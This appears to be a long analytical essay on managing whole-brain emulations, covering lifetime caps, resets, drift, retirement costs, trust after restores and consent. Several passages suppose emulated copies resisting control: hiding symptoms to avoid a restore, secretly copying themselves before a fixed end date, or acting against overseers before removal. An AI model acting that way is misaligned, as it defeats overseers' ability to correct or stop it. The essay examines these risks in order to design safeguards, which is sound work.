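Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, which covers quick and abstract thinking, from crystallised intelligence, which comes from accumulated knowledge. According to the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Longevity Literacy*, fluid intelligence peaks at around 20. But a combined measure that also counts abilities gained from experience, such as financial literacy and moral reasoning, peaks at about 55 to 60, depending on which abilities researchers include. Hanson expects most emulations to be near a peak of 50 subjective years or more.

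The Center for Retirement Research's *Inside the Minds of Older Workers* describes a 2009 experiment that compared young and old air traffic controllers with young and old people who had never done the job. Participants had to reroute two simulated aircraft on a collision course. The young controllers did best, taking six seconds, even though the old controllers had decades more experience. This suggests that in a job that needs very fast thinking, age can reduce a worker's performance more than experience improves it. It doesn't suggest that experience itself does harm. To test that, researchers would have to give old controllers and equally old beginners a task new to both and see whether the controllers learned it more slowly.

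In *Can you think of exceptions?*, commenters argue about Max Planck's remark that new scientific ideas win only when their opponents die. One takes it as a sign of inflexibility that biological ageing doesn't easily explain. Another replies that declining fluid intelligence and ordinary incentives explain it well enough. On the incentives, this commenter argues that a professor who has mastered the old theory has the most to lose from a new one. The commenters disagree about the size and importance of the decline in fluid intelligence, and none has data on the effect of experience alone.

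If incentives are the cause, an emulation with a perfectly preserved brain might still refuse to learn, since it can support itself with what it already knows. Overseers might then get better results by rewarding it for retraining than by replacing it. Language learning gives Hanson's view somewhat more support. Most people who learn a second language at twenty keep an accent, even though their brains are close to their healthiest. But the cause may be a biological timetable rather than years of speaking the first language, in which case a copy that never ages would get no worse.

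Inflexibility also matters less for a fast emulation because the outside world changes little during its career. At *s* = 1,000, a career of 50 subjective years takes 18 calendar days. The emulation would still have to keep up with its fast colleagues, who might overturn their field several times in that period.

### When a cap reduces failures

Even if old minds break down, the value of a cap on subjective lifetime depends on how the risk of breakdown changes with age, measured as subjective time since the copy left its tested saved state.

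Suppose a million copies are at work, with ages spread evenly between zero and the cap. When one breaks down, the overseers replace it with another of the same age. If every copy has a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking down each subjective year, regardless of age, replacing old copies with fresh ones does not reduce the number of breakdowns, which will be 5,000 a year under any cap.

If the risk rises in proportion to age, a copy of age *t* has a yearly risk of *kt*, where *k* is a constant. With a cap of *C* years, the average copy is *C*/2 years old, so the average risk is *kC*/2, and halving the cap halves the risk. But the risk could instead be highest at the start, while a copy is getting used to a new body and to being a program, and then settle at a low level. In that case a short cap raises the average risk, because a larger share of copies is in the first year at any given time.

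| Cap | Breakdowns a year, constant risk | Breakdowns a year, rising risk | Breakdowns a year, risky start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 5,000 | 10,000 | 4,500 |
| 50 years | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 25 years | 5,000 | 2,500 | 6,000 |
| 10 years | 5,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 1 year | 5,000 | 100 | 54,000 |

In this table, the rising risk reaches 1 per cent a year at age 50. The risky start has a risk of 5.4 per cent in the first year and 0.4 per cent in each later year. These rates are invented, and were chosen so that the three cases agree at a cap of 50 years.

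Nobody knows which case is closest to the truth. Hanson's account resembles another case, in which the risk stays low for a century or more and then climbs. A cap of 50 years would then prevent no more degradation than a cap of 90. Hanson also expects older emulations to be less neurotic, less inclined to lie or commit crimes, and more trusting and conscientious, as older people tend to be, which would favour long careers.

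The 50-year test runs that overseers might use to choose a template could also show whether the risk of breakdown is constant or rises over time. With 1,000 copies, a constant risk would produce about 50 breakdowns in the first decade and nearly as many in the last. The rising risk in the table would produce about 10 in the first decade and somewhat under 90 in the last, depending on how overseers replaced the copies that failed. The runs would not measure the risk after 50 years.

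All of this assumes that somebody notices each breakdown. If nobody does, a cap on subjective lifetime helps even when the risk is constant, because it removes failed copies along with healthy ones. With a risk of 0.5 per cent a year and no detection, a cap of 50 years leaves 11.5 per cent of the working copies in a failed state at any time, compared with 2.5 per cent for a cap of 10 years. The same number of copies fail each year under either cap, but the shorter cap leaves them less time to do damage.

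A cap also limits value drift, which can build up without any breakdown. If an emulation's values drift steadily in one direction, halving the cap halves the maximum drift. If they drift at random, the typical drift grows with the square root of time, so halving the cap reduces it by only about 29 per cent. Silent failure and drift seem better reasons for a cap than the inflexibility Hanson describes, since overseers would probably notice a worker who could no longer learn.

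### An hour, a career or a century

In Hanson's scenario, the shortest lives belong to "spurs", copies that an emulation makes at the start of its working day, usually for a single task, and that end or retire by the end of it. Many of the tasks take one subjective hour. He expects spurs to do most of the work because they cost a half or a third as much as ordinary workers. The saving roughly matches the computing that ordinary workers use while resting, which spurs avoid because they start fresh and finish before they need to sleep. An emulation that works 12 hours of every 24 uses two hours of computing for each hour of work, and one that works eight uses three.

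Spurs also suit jobs that involve secrets. A police spur could read someone's private records, report only violations of the law and then end, erasing its memory of everything else it had read. Overseers could audit an emulation's diary in the same way.

Whatever a spur (a copy made for one short task) learns from its work is lost, except for what it reports. An ordinary worker that costs twice as much is a better buy only if its experience makes it twice as productive, which is unlikely for a job like checking invoices. But a mathematician who needs a year just to understand a problem can't solve it as a spur that lasts an hour.

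Spurs are not necessarily safe from drift either. A scheduled reset starts every copy from the same old state, but a spur starts from its original's current state. If the original has worked for 80 years, the spur begins its hour with 80 years of drift. A cap therefore has to count all subjective time since the tested state, including time lived before the latest copy was made.

Overseers can give copies short lives without training each one separately, by starting them all from one trained saved state. Hanson noted in 1994 that if uploads had a capacity limit, investors might be willing to train only backups saved below some critical age. Later technical changes would still require new training, and a workforce copied from one old saved state could fall behind all at once.

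Knowledge of a particular project is harder to hand over. If each new researcher needs a year to become familiar with the project, then under a cap of 10 years researchers spend a tenth of their working time learning it. A cap of 50 years, about the length of a career, reduces this to 2 per cent, and a cap of 100 years reduces it to 1 per cent. Raising the cap from 50 years to 100 therefore saves only one percentage point of working time, while it doubles the breakdowns in the rising case above. The longer cap might still be worthwhile for a problem that needs 80 years of one person's thought.

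Human lifespans give another reason to prefer a career-length limit. Someone scanned at 45 who works for 50 years reaches a subjective age of 95, and many people have lived that long, although with ageing brains. A hundred years of work would take the same person to 145, which nobody has reached. A cap of around 50 years seems a sensible starting point, and overseers could lengthen it if test copies did well.

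### What slow retirement costs

Hanson describes slow retirement as very cheap, because the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, for speeds from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. A worker at *s* = 1,000 who retires to human speed costs 0.1 per cent as much as before. But if careers last 18 calendar days, a post at the original speed produces about 20 retirees a year. After ten calendar years, the yearly upkeep of its 200 retirees is 20 per cent of the yearly cost of the post, and after 50 years it equals that cost.

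Slowing the workers doesn't reduce the cost of retirement relative to the cost of the post. At *s* = 100 there are only two retirees a year, but each costs 1 per cent as much as a worker. If nobody leaves retirement, the upkeep after *y* calendar years is *y*/*C* times the cost of the post at any *s*, where *C* is the career length in years.

| Cap | Calendar length of a career at *s* = 1,000 | New retirees per post each year | Upkeep at human speed after ten years, compared with the post |
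|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.6 seconds | 8.8 million | 88,000 times as much |
| 10 years | 3.7 days | 100 | the same |
| 50 years | 18 days | 20 | 20% |
| 100 years | 37 days | 10 | 10% |

Overseers clearly cannot retire spurs at human speed. To cut the spurs' upkeep to 20 per cent of the post after ten years, they would have to run each spur at about two millionths of human speed, which gives it 72 subjective seconds per calendar year.

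Overseers might instead want each career to pay for its own retirement through a fund. A 50-year career at *s* = 1,000 uses 5 per cent of the post's yearly budget. If the fund earns 5 per cent a year, keeping one retiree at human speed for ever requires 2 per cent of that budget. This adds 40 per cent to the cost of the career, or 4 per cent if the retiree runs at a tenth of human speed. In Hanson's scenario, the economy doubles at least every month, according to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of his book. If the fund grew at that rate, human-speed retirement would add only about a quarter of 1 per cent. Whether retirement is very cheap therefore depends heavily on how fast the economy grows and computing gets cheaper.

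Fifty subjective years of retirement take the same amount of computing at any speed, so running a retiree more slowly only spreads that computing over more calendar time. Grace explains that a slow emulation also needs as much memory as a fast one, so below a certain speed memory becomes the main cost and slowing down further saves little. Hanson's estimates of that speed run from a millionth to a hundred-trillionth of human speed. Grace writes that at these rates, "immortality looks a lot like dying." At Hanson's middle estimate, a ten-billionth, an emulation that had been running since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

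The review in Reason mentions another possibility, archiving an emulation and waking it now and then to see what has happened. The emulation needs only storage between wakings.

### Dependence on a faster society

Running a retired emulation slowly saves money but takes more calendar time, during which its host may go bankrupt, lose a war or reassign the computers. Suppose the chance of this is 2 per cent a year. A career lasting 18 calendar days then carries a risk of 0.1 per cent. Fifty subjective years of retirement at human speed take 50 calendar years and have a 64 per cent chance of being cut short. At a tenth of human speed they take 500 calendar years, and the chance of completing them is about 1 in 24,000.

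Hanson accepts that civilisation's instability limits how long a slow retiree can expect to live. He told MIT IDE that the age of emulations might last only a year or two before something else replaced it. If so, a worker who retired to human speed after a 50-year career might have only a year or two left, and one who retired to a millionth of human speed would experience about a minute.

Slow retirees would also find it hard to defend their interests. Workers at *s* = 1,000 could spend a subjective decade debating whether to cut off the retirees, while less than four days passed for a retiree at human speed. A retiree at a millionth of human speed who received a week's notice would have 0.6 subjective seconds to respond. Legal protection would have to come from someone running as fast as the decision-makers.

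Retirement separates an emulation from its working friends. For each hour that a human-speed retiree lives, a colleague still working at *s* = 1,000 lives six weeks. Hanson compares retirees to ghosts, and expects virtual spaces to hide them unless somebody asks to see them. Team members who retire together keep each other company, and one ten-person team would produce 200 retirees a year. Retirement at human speed also returns emulations to the same speed as biological people, so a retiree could have lunch with its family without slowing down. Much slower retirement would lose this advantage.

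A copy retired to human speed is useful to overseers because they can ask it to explain its past decisions at a pace that suits both sides. If it has drifted dangerously, it now has a thousandth as much subjective time to plan as it had at work, but it should still lose its access to the project.

### Overstaying and the last day at work

An emulation approaching its cap may be the most valuable worker on its project, and its manager will want to keep it a little longer. At *s* = 1,000, postponing the decision by a week would add 19 subjective years and turn a 50-year cap into a 69-year one. In the rising case, the risk in the last year would then be 38 per cent higher than under the original cap. The cap should therefore take effect automatically, with the successor starting a year early to learn the project. This overlap would take up about 2 per cent of a 50-year career.

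Competition would not enforce a cap on subjective lifetime. In Hanson's scenario, an emulation retires when it can no longer compete, so one whose values had changed could keep working for centuries if its work stayed good. Another risk is that exceptions to the cap would tend to go to the copies best at arguing for them, which would give those copies the most time to drift.

A fixed end date also has a drawback. A worker that knows the date has less to lose as it approaches, like employees who are about to leave or politicians in their last permitted term. The worker might neglect tasks with long-term benefits, hide a copy of itself or fill its notes with instructions for its successor. Hanson doesn't expect copies to resist being ended. The reviewer in Reason thinks ending them could be a huge source of conflict, but concedes that a copy with only enough computing time for its task would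 have little scope to rebel. A career worker would have more scope than a spur, because it has 50 years to plan instead of an hour.

Slow retirement gives the worker something to lose if its work proves faulty. Faults may not be found until months after an 18-day career has ended, and overseers could set the speed of the worker's retirement according to what they find, much as an employer can withhold a pension. This only works if the worker trusts the overseers to grant the retirement it has earned, and if they judge its work fairly.

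Alternatively, they could choose the end date by lottery. With a 2 per cent chance of retirement each subjective year, the average career would last 50 years and no worker would know which year was its last. But 13 per cent would still be working after a century. A firm limit at 70 years would prevent this, although about a quarter of the workers would reach it and know in advance which year was their last.

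Neither a pension nor a lottery would do much to deter a copy that has come to believe its overseers are making a terrible mistake. It might willingly give up its retirement to stop them, and the lifetime cap would give it a reason to act before it was removed. Overseers could withdraw its access to anything dangerous a year or two before it reached the cap and let it spend the remaining time teaching its successor, but by then it would have had decades to prepare.

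## Whether resets destroy the grounds for trusting an emulation

Restores, scheduled resets and runtime caps limit how far an emulation can drift from the person the overseers examined. They also remove memories, and some reasons for trusting people depend on memory. Someone who lends money to a friend relies on her honesty and on her remembering the loan. A reset may strengthen one reason for trust while removing another, so it helps to consider each reason separately.

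### Five grounds for trust

The case for emulations started from their likeness to a known person. If colleagues found the template honest for thirty years, they can expect a copy whose mind closely resembles hers to be honest too, even if they have never met it.

A record of conduct shows what somebody did when something was at stake. The record remains whatever happens to the emulation, but it is a good guide only to a mind similar to the one that produced it.

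An emulation that remembers its promises and relationships can keep its word without a reminder. It also has a motive to do so, since most people find it harder to let down somebody they remember than somebody they know only as a name in a file.

People also behave well because they will have to answer for what they do. Suppose a copy would gain *G* once by cheating a partner, or *v* a week by staying honest for as long as it works. A selfish copy with *n* weeks left does better by staying honest only if *nv* is greater than *G*. At the start of a fifty-year career, *n* is about 2,600, but under a weekly reset it is at most one. The threat of erasure adds little deterrence if the copy will lose its memory within a week anyway. A copy that cares about its successors as much as itself would stay honest regardless, so the weaker incentive matters most when the overseers are unsure of the copy's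 motives.

Restoring an emulation from a backup makes it unclear who should answer for a crime committed before the restore. English courts can try a defendant who has no memory of the alleged crime, because he is still the person accused of committing it. But a restored copy comes from a state saved before the crime, so punishing it would mean punishing a mind for something that only a later version of it had done.

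Finally, people trust those who learn from their mistakes. After nearly losing a patient to a wrong dose, a surgeon may check doses for the rest of her career more carefully than any written warning would have made her.

| Ground for trust | Restore after damage | Scheduled reset | Replacement at a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness to a known person | Returns to its level at the backup | Stays high throughout | Fades over a career, then returns |
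| Record of conduct | Later conduct becomes a warning | Many short runs from one state | A whole career, which helps to predict the successor's |
| Memory of promises and relationships | Nothing since the backup | Nothing from earlier intervals | The successor has none, but a retired copy still does |
| A future self that answers | The copy that acted no longer runs | Only until the next reset | Until the cap, or into retirement |
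| Learning from mistakes | The lesson goes with the damage | Only what the notes convey | Decades of it, then a fresh start |

### What survival needs and what trust needs

Shulman quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness, psychological continuity or both, with the right kind of cause, rather than strict personal identity. Connectedness means direct links between two states of mind, as when somebody remembers an experience or carries out an earlier intention. Continuity needs only overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of eighty may have few direct links to herself at ten, but each day of her life was strongly connected to the day before.

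Continuity and connectedness can diverge widely in an emulation. If a copy loses 5 per cent of its remaining direct links to its saved state each subjective year, it will have 60 per cent of them after ten years and only 8 per cent after fifty, even though the chain of connections has never broken. A copy near a fifty-year cap might therefore be continuous with its template but barely connected to her. The fresh copy that replaces it is strongly connected to the template, but no chain runs to it from the retiring worker, because the two copies branched separately from the same saved state.

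Philosophers disagree even about easier cases. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. He points out that the question covers only the relation between a person and their descendants, whereas a restored emulation and the later self that was erased only share an ancestor.

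People can decide whether to trust an emulation without settling whether it survives a reset. For a patient who wants a careful doctor, it is enough that the emulation resembles one. A creditor needs somebody who accepts the debt, which might be a company whose entire staff has changed since the loan, but not the debtor's identical twin, however alike they are. Continuity doesn't guarantee trustworthiness either, since someone who has gradually turned cruel is as continuous with their earlier self as anybody else. A reset emulation might fail to survive in Parfit's sense and still be safe to rely on for many purposes, though whether the emulation itself accepts this is a separate question.

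### How resets could add to trust

Shulman proposes to keep replacing working copies of an emulation with new ones made from a tested saved state. The proposal relies on the fact that anyone who deals with such a copy is dealing with nearly the same person the overseers examined.

Resets also make an emulation's track record easier to use. Ten years of weekly resets produce about 520 runs from one state, and if none goes wrong, the weekly failure rate is probably below 0.6 per cent. The next run starts from the same state, so the estimate applies to it too, provided that its notes and work are similar. A copy that runs continuously for ten years without going wrong has just as many good weeks, but it began each one in a different state of mind, and it will begin the next with more experience than it had in any earlier week.

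Partners could test in advance whether an emulation would keep an agreement. Before signing, a cautious minister could ask the overseers to start a spare copy, offer it the same terms and then tempt it to break them. Human negotiators can't be tested this way, although the test is only as reliable as the staging is convincing.

Resets can be a reason to trust an emulation whose job involves secrets. Shulman's treaty inspectors would work in joint teams drawn from the rival countries. If the teams regularly return to saved states, they forget what they learned, and each country can let them in without fearing that the knowledge will help an attacker. With human inspectors, it would have to rely on a promise of secrecy. But both countries would need proof that nobody had kept a copy of the inspectors with those memories, and Shulman's sketch does not explain how they would get it.

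### Where a tested record runs out

A record covers only situations that have already come up. I. J. Good developed a way to estimate what it leaves out from an idea of Alan Turing's. The chance that the next case is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of cases. If overseers stage 1,000 situations and 50 kinds appear only once, about 5 per cent of future cases will be of a new kind. An adviser who makes one important decision a day would face an untested kind of situation about every 20 days. Even this estimate assumes that the job resembles the tests, and a war or a huge bribe might not resemble anything the overseers staged.

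A continuous copy also meets new situations, but each is new to it only once. Someone who has refused a bribe remembers what the approach felt like and what nearly persuaded them. A reset copy faces every bribe as if it were the first, with at most a note about earlier ones.

Testing for loyalty might make this worse. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that genetic and cultural evolution have already fitted human minds for loyal teams, so making them more loyal would probably weaken some other trait, such as mental agility. An emulation would need agility most in new situations. Hanson offers no measurements of this trade-off.

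A more ordinary difficulty is that a copy that resets weekly forgets every promise that lasts longer than a week. It can read that it promised to support the finance minister's budget, but it can't remember why it agreed or what it thought of her. It might still keep the promise out of respect for someone else's word, as people keep a dead parent's promises. That motive is real but probably weaker when keeping the promise becomes difficult.

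A reset emulation also never matures, and other people may value the changes it loses. In the replication study *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, about 800 participants rated how much various changes in a person reflected that person's true self. Morally good changes averaged 6.81, neutral ones 5.74 and bad ones 5.23. Partners might similarly feel that an emulated adviser that had become more patient over ten years was more truly itself than its saved state. The ratings concern short descriptions of other people, so they are weak evidence about working relationships. They also suggest that partners may be biased towards seeing the changes they like as growth and the rest as drift.

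### Evidence from dementia and amnesia

Nobody can return a human being to an earlier state, but illness sometimes damages memory and spares character, or does the reverse. *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2015) surveyed 248 relatives and friends of patients, recruited through online support groups. Of the patients, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, 76 had frontotemporal dementia and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement and served as a comparison. Participants rated the patient's symptoms and how much the patient had changed on 15 moral traits and 15 others. They also answered questions such as whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger.

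They rated how far the patient was still "the same person underneath" on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages were 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. The three diseases interfered with daily life to about the same degree. Across all the patients, moral change predicted perceived change in identity with a standardised coefficient of 0.73. The coefficient for memory loss was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Moral change was also associated with worse relationships, apparently because the patient no longer seemed like the same person.

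Strohminger and Nichols's findings are good evidence that people can lose much of their memory and still seem like themselves to those who know them, but weaker evidence about trust. The same person rated both the patient's morals and the patient's identity, so a hurt spouse could have marked down both. The combined analysis also used 15 items for moral traits but only one for memory. In a separate analysis of the Alzheimer's patients, with five memory items, the coefficient was 0.28 for memory loss and 0.52 for moral change. The memory result was not statistically significant, but 114 patients are too few to rule out a real effect.

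Trustworthiness was one of the 15 moral traits. Across all the patients, it changed fairly closely with the others, with a loading of 0.67 on their common factor. Among the Alzheimer's patients, its loading was only 0.40, the lowest of the 15. The researchers don't comment on this, and it may be chance, but it is what one would expect if families stopped relying on people who forgot things while still thinking them kind and honest.

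Other research on carers is mixed. *Are spousal carers' perceptions of continuity and discontinuity within the relationship influenced by the symptoms of dementia?* reports no correlation between patients' memory symptoms and their spouses' sense that the relationship had continued. But according to the review *Views on dementia among informal caregivers of people with dementia*, some carers say the patient has become a different person, and some describe taking on a parent's role. A wife may feel that her husband is still himself but no longer let him handle the money.

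In *Nothing Personal* (2018), Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom object to the whole line of research, arguing that many of the experiments fail to separate identity from similarity. A man who loses his conscience is unlike his old self, but he still owes his debts. Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The moral self and moral duties*, reply by asking what people think they owe to someone who has changed. They had 290 Americans imagine that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of a loved one and a stranger. When nothing else changed, 76 per cent said the patient with the loved one's brain was the real loved one. The figure was 63 per cent if the patients had also lost their memories, and 51 per cent if they had lost their moral conscience. When participants were told that only one patient could live, more of them chose to save neither if the patients had lost their conscience.

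Everett and colleagues conclude that people are judging something like identity, since a loss of similarity alone shouldn't cancel a duty. But the patients in their story felt nothing when the scientist threatened to torture people they had loved, and a participant might refuse to save such a patient because he sounds dangerous. A more basic problem is that the study concerns what we owe a person, while trusting an emulation after a reset depends on what we can expect from it.

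Patients with profound amnesia provide evidence about how people behave when they can't form lasting memories. The best known, H.M., could form almost none after brain surgery in 1953. Suzanne Corkin, who studied him for decades, described him as courteous and altruistic, with high moral standards, according to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*. He told her he was glad that what doctors had learned from him had helped others. But this is one observer's description of a man who lived under other people's care and had little opportunity to betray anybody.

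McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, tested five men with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for remembering events, and eleven similar men without such damage. Each man read 50 short scenarios and decided what he would do. The two groups agreed on ordinary moral choices. For example, almost nobody would have left a bleeding stranger by the road to protect their car seats. The groups differed over harder dilemmas, such as whether a submarine captain should shoot a dying sailor so that the rest of the crew has enough oxygen. The patients accepted such killings in 34 per cent of cases, and the men without hippocampal damage accepted them in 65 per cent.

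The men without brain damage said they had pictured the consequences and gradually worked out rules for when harm was excusable, while the patients mostly went by what felt right in each case. Studies of other amnesic patients have had mixed results, so results from five men can't settle the question. McCormick and colleagues' findings give some support to the idea that everyday moral judgement outlasts memory, but not to the idea that difficult decisions stay the same. The difference may not apply to a reset emulation, because its hippocampus would be intact and it could still imagine the consequences of a choice.

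Amnesia harms relationships more than manners. *Memory as Social Glue* (Davidson, Drouin and colleagues, 2012) describes two men who became amnesic as adults but were still friendly and polite. K.C. had made no close friends in the three decades since his accident, and D.A. had made one in the two decades since his illness. Comparison men had made an average of about five and three over the same periods, though with such small numbers the difference was not statistically significant. Both patients had a normal number of close relationships, but at least 80 per cent of each man's were with close family, compared with about half for other men. There are exceptions, such as an amnesic woman mentioned in the paper who made several close friends and remarried.

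Direct evidence also counts against the claim that memory loss leaves character unharmed. *Examining the role of memory in social cognition* summarises a study in which people who became amnesic as adults reported less empathy than others, and did not become more helpful after an exercise meant to arouse empathy. It is unknown whether they care less about answering for their actions later. In Washington University's *Those with episodic amnesia are not ‘stuck in time’*, the philosopher Carl Craver objects to writers' common description of such patients as stuck in time, on the grounds that nobody had tested what they know about time.

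This work makes it plausible that decency can survive without memory. But none of these researchers watched a patient keep or break an important promise under temptation, which is what an emulation's partners would most want to know about. Amnesia is also a better comparison for some safeguards than for others. K.C. could not retain a new event for an afternoon, so he is a fair analogy for an emulation that resets every hour. An emulation restored once from a backup is more like someone who has woken from a long coma. It has a healthy memory with a gap in it and can make new friends normally.

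### An adviser restored to year two

Suppose that an emulation has advised a government for ten subjective years at an average of ten times human speed. One calendar year has passed outside. The adviser has become secretive and hostile towards one ministry, so the overseers restore it to year two. It loses eight years, which its human partners experienced as the last nine and a half months. They can still rely on some things:

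- The adviser's character as of year two, if it was sound then. The erased years count against it, though, because they are the best available evidence of what this person becomes in this job.
- Agreements from the first two years. If the adviser made agreements at a steady rate, these are a fifth of the total.
- Its ignorance of anything it learned later. A minister who regrets confiding in it has less to worry about, unless someone opens the archived copy of its old state.
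- Its published analyses, once somebody has checked those written after the trouble began.

People can't rely on a restored emulation to remember promises made after its saved copy, to know how a negotiation stands, or to judge the people it deals with. *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* describes how memories of the way people have treated us shape what we expect them to do. Suppose a minister lies to an emulated adviser, which is later restored from a copy saved before the lie. The adviser no longer knows about the lie, but the minister remembers it and knows that it worked, so the restore has made the adviser easier to deceive.

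A briefing would help, but it could overcorrect. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reports that when patients with hippocampal damage learned that someone had done something wrong, they changed their opinion of that person's character even more than healthy people did, perhaps because they had less other information to weigh it against. An adviser who reads about one lie but has no memory of a hundred ordinary meetings with the person who told it might react the same way.

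### Substitutes for memory

The obvious remedy is a register of commitments, each signed by the adviser and its partner at the time. Without the second signature, people could invent promises and attribute them to an adviser who can't contradict them. If the adviser made three commitments a week, it would have about 1,250 to read from the lost eight years. At a minute each, that would take 21 subjective hours, or two calendar hours at ten times human speed. This is easy after a single restore, but a copy that resets every week would spend half of each forty-hour week rereading them, so it would have to look up entries only as they became relevant.

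A register of promises records their wording but not what both sides understood by them. It works well enough for "deliver the report by June" but poorly for "I'll support you if the committee turns nasty". Secret promises would also need sealed entries and someone trusted to open them.

Knowing about a promise doesn't oblige the restored adviser to keep it. Before the state is saved, though, the template could agree that every copy will honour what any other copy signs. Business partners already accept liability for each other's agreements, often without knowing about them. In his reply to Shulman, Hanson similarly suggests that emulations can accept the terms of their lives before anyone creates them. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade would achieve most of the coordination that Shulman wants from shared values.

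This rule lets a damaged copy bind all the healthy ones. A fault can stay hidden for a long time, so even promises made well before anyone noticed it may have come from a damaged mind. If overseers cancelled every doubtful promise, no partner could be sure that a promise would last. It would be better to have a fresh copy from the year-two state review and co-sign each major commitment. Partners would then have the word of both the adviser who knows the situation and the person the overseers tested, though the two might still share a blind spot.

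Money can partly replace a future self that can be held accountable. The government could deposit a sum that goes to the partner if any copy breaks an agreement. This works when a court can tell whether somebody broke the agreement and how much damage it caused. It does little to secure an adviser's most valuable promise, to speak up when it thinks the government is making a mistake, because it is so hard to prove that an adviser kept a concern to itself.

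The remaining remedy is to keep one copy running continuously to supervise the reset ones. It would remember the promises, know the people and learn from mistakes. But it would also drift, which is worse in a supervisor than in an ordinary worker because every fresh copy would take its guidance. The fresh copies would be inclined to believe it, as they would notes from an earlier copy. It would also have little time to get to know them, since supervising 100 copies in a forty-hour week would leave 24 minutes for each.

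A slow reference copy, like the one proposed earlier for measuring drift, would change less. A copy started from the year-two state and run at human speed would gain less than ten months of experience while the adviser lived eight years, and it could sit in on the meetings with ministers. After the restore, it could introduce the adviser to people the adviser no longer remembered and explain what had been agreed. It would know only what it had witnessed, so the adviser's private reasoning over those eight years would still be lost.

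Overseers could limit this copy to reporting what happened and raising the alarm, with no power to give orders, and check its account against the register. The copy would still be difficult to reset, because they keep it for its memories. Having two such copies with staggered terms would make this easier, since one could retire every few years while the other still remembered the period. Central banks stagger their board members' terms in much the same way.

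## Consent, welfare and control of the safeguards

Ministers might happily work with an adviser restored to year two, even if the adviser who lived the other eight years thought of the restore as its own death. The emulation's opinion matters in practice because most safeguards depend on its cooperation. Suppose the mathematician who came to suspect her colleagues had noticed early that her thoughts were becoming strange. She might ask for a restore if she expected to lose a few bad months of memory, but she would have good reason to keep quiet if she expected it to kill her. In the earlier calculation for a twenty-year project with yearly saves, the expected time rose from 23 years to 32 when the average delay in noticing a breakdown rose from one year to five. Fear of a restore could plausibly cause a delay of that size.

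She would hide her symptoms even if she were wrong about death, but whether the overseers wrong her by restoring her may depend on whether she is right.

### Killing, forgetting or sacrifice

When Armstrong proposed resetting a scientist every subjective hour, one reply called it mass murder. Armstrong shared the worry. He found the idea hideous and would consider it only because everyone else's life was at stake. If each reset kills someone, the number of deaths would be very large, since at *s* = 1,000 the scientist would go through nearly nine million resets in a calendar year.

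Hanson expects emulations to see the end of a short-lived copy as closer to forgetting, like an evening that a drinker can't remember the next day. Another reply to Armstrong similarly compared a reset to removing some memories from a person in frozen storage and then waking them. On this view, the scientist loses a thousand years of memories, an hour at a time, and nobody dies. Both sides agree about what the computer does but disagree about whether the copy that lived through the hour was a separate person or part of a longer life.

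The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel treats the loss as a matter of degree. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, he imagines an artificial person called Shriya who is destroyed in a parachuting accident and restored from a five-month-old backup. She has to retake her knitting course but has lost little else. If the backup were ten years old, the loss would be much greater, and if it dated from when she was five, it would be much more like death. Anders Sandberg, who wrote *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), speaks of "partial deaths" in an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*. He points out that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and because it permanently ends someone's experience and identity. Restoring from a backup avoids part of that harm.

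If death comes in degrees, Armstrong's hourly reset is a very small loss each time, and ending a copy after a fifty-year career is a very large one, even if a fresh copy of the template takes over its job. It is less clear whether nine million small losses add up to a large one.

Shulman's proposal doesn't require anyone to settle whether deletion is death. His copies agree to deletion because they care more about their shared aims than about their own survival, and they want to stop before their values diverge. People sometimes accept death for a cause, and several people in the discussion of Armstrong's idea said they would volunteer. One wanted shorter trial runs first, and wanted to be in a good mood when the main state was saved. But if a reset is a sacrifice, its justification depends heavily on the copy's consent.

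### What surveys say about survival

People disagree even on whether an emulation would be the person who was scanned. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 22 people who work on preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Sixteen (73 per cent) at least leaned towards the view that emulation would be a genuine revival, with the person's experience continuing. Five at least leaned against it, and one was unsure. The group is small and has an unusual interest in the answer, and 24 of the 46 people invited didn't respond. In another survey cited in the paper, only about half of the cryonicists thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

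In the survey that Shulman cites, philosophers are more doubtful about the body-copying machine. In a more recent survey, 40 per cent said that the traveller dies and 35 per cent that the traveller survives. That question doesn't involve a computer model, so it is only an indirect guide to their views on emulation.

None of these figures is about resets, and someone can accept uploading but still object to resets. As McKenzie and colleagues explain, some supporters of emulation believe that every branch immediately becomes a distinct person, so ending it is death. Others think that identity consists mainly of memories, which might make it permissible to delete a branch as long as its memories persist. A scheduled reset does not meet even that condition, because it erases the memories formed since the saved state.

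### Consent before the scan

Overseers could ask the template to agree to resets before the scan. Every copy would then remember agreeing and why. Some psychiatric patients sign comparable instructions while they are well, asking doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. The usual justification is that the patient will benefit and may later be grateful. An erased copy cannot be grateful later, and the benefit goes to the project or to other copies. The template is also agreeing to something that a different mind may have to suffer. Medical research seems a better comparison, and its volunteers can withdraw at any time, whatever they signed.

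The template's agreement should count as strong evidence of what her copies will accept, but it shouldn't override a copy that now objects. If that copy is dangerous, overseers can pause it. The copy keeps its memories and doesn't experience the pause, so overseers can take time to think without erasing it.

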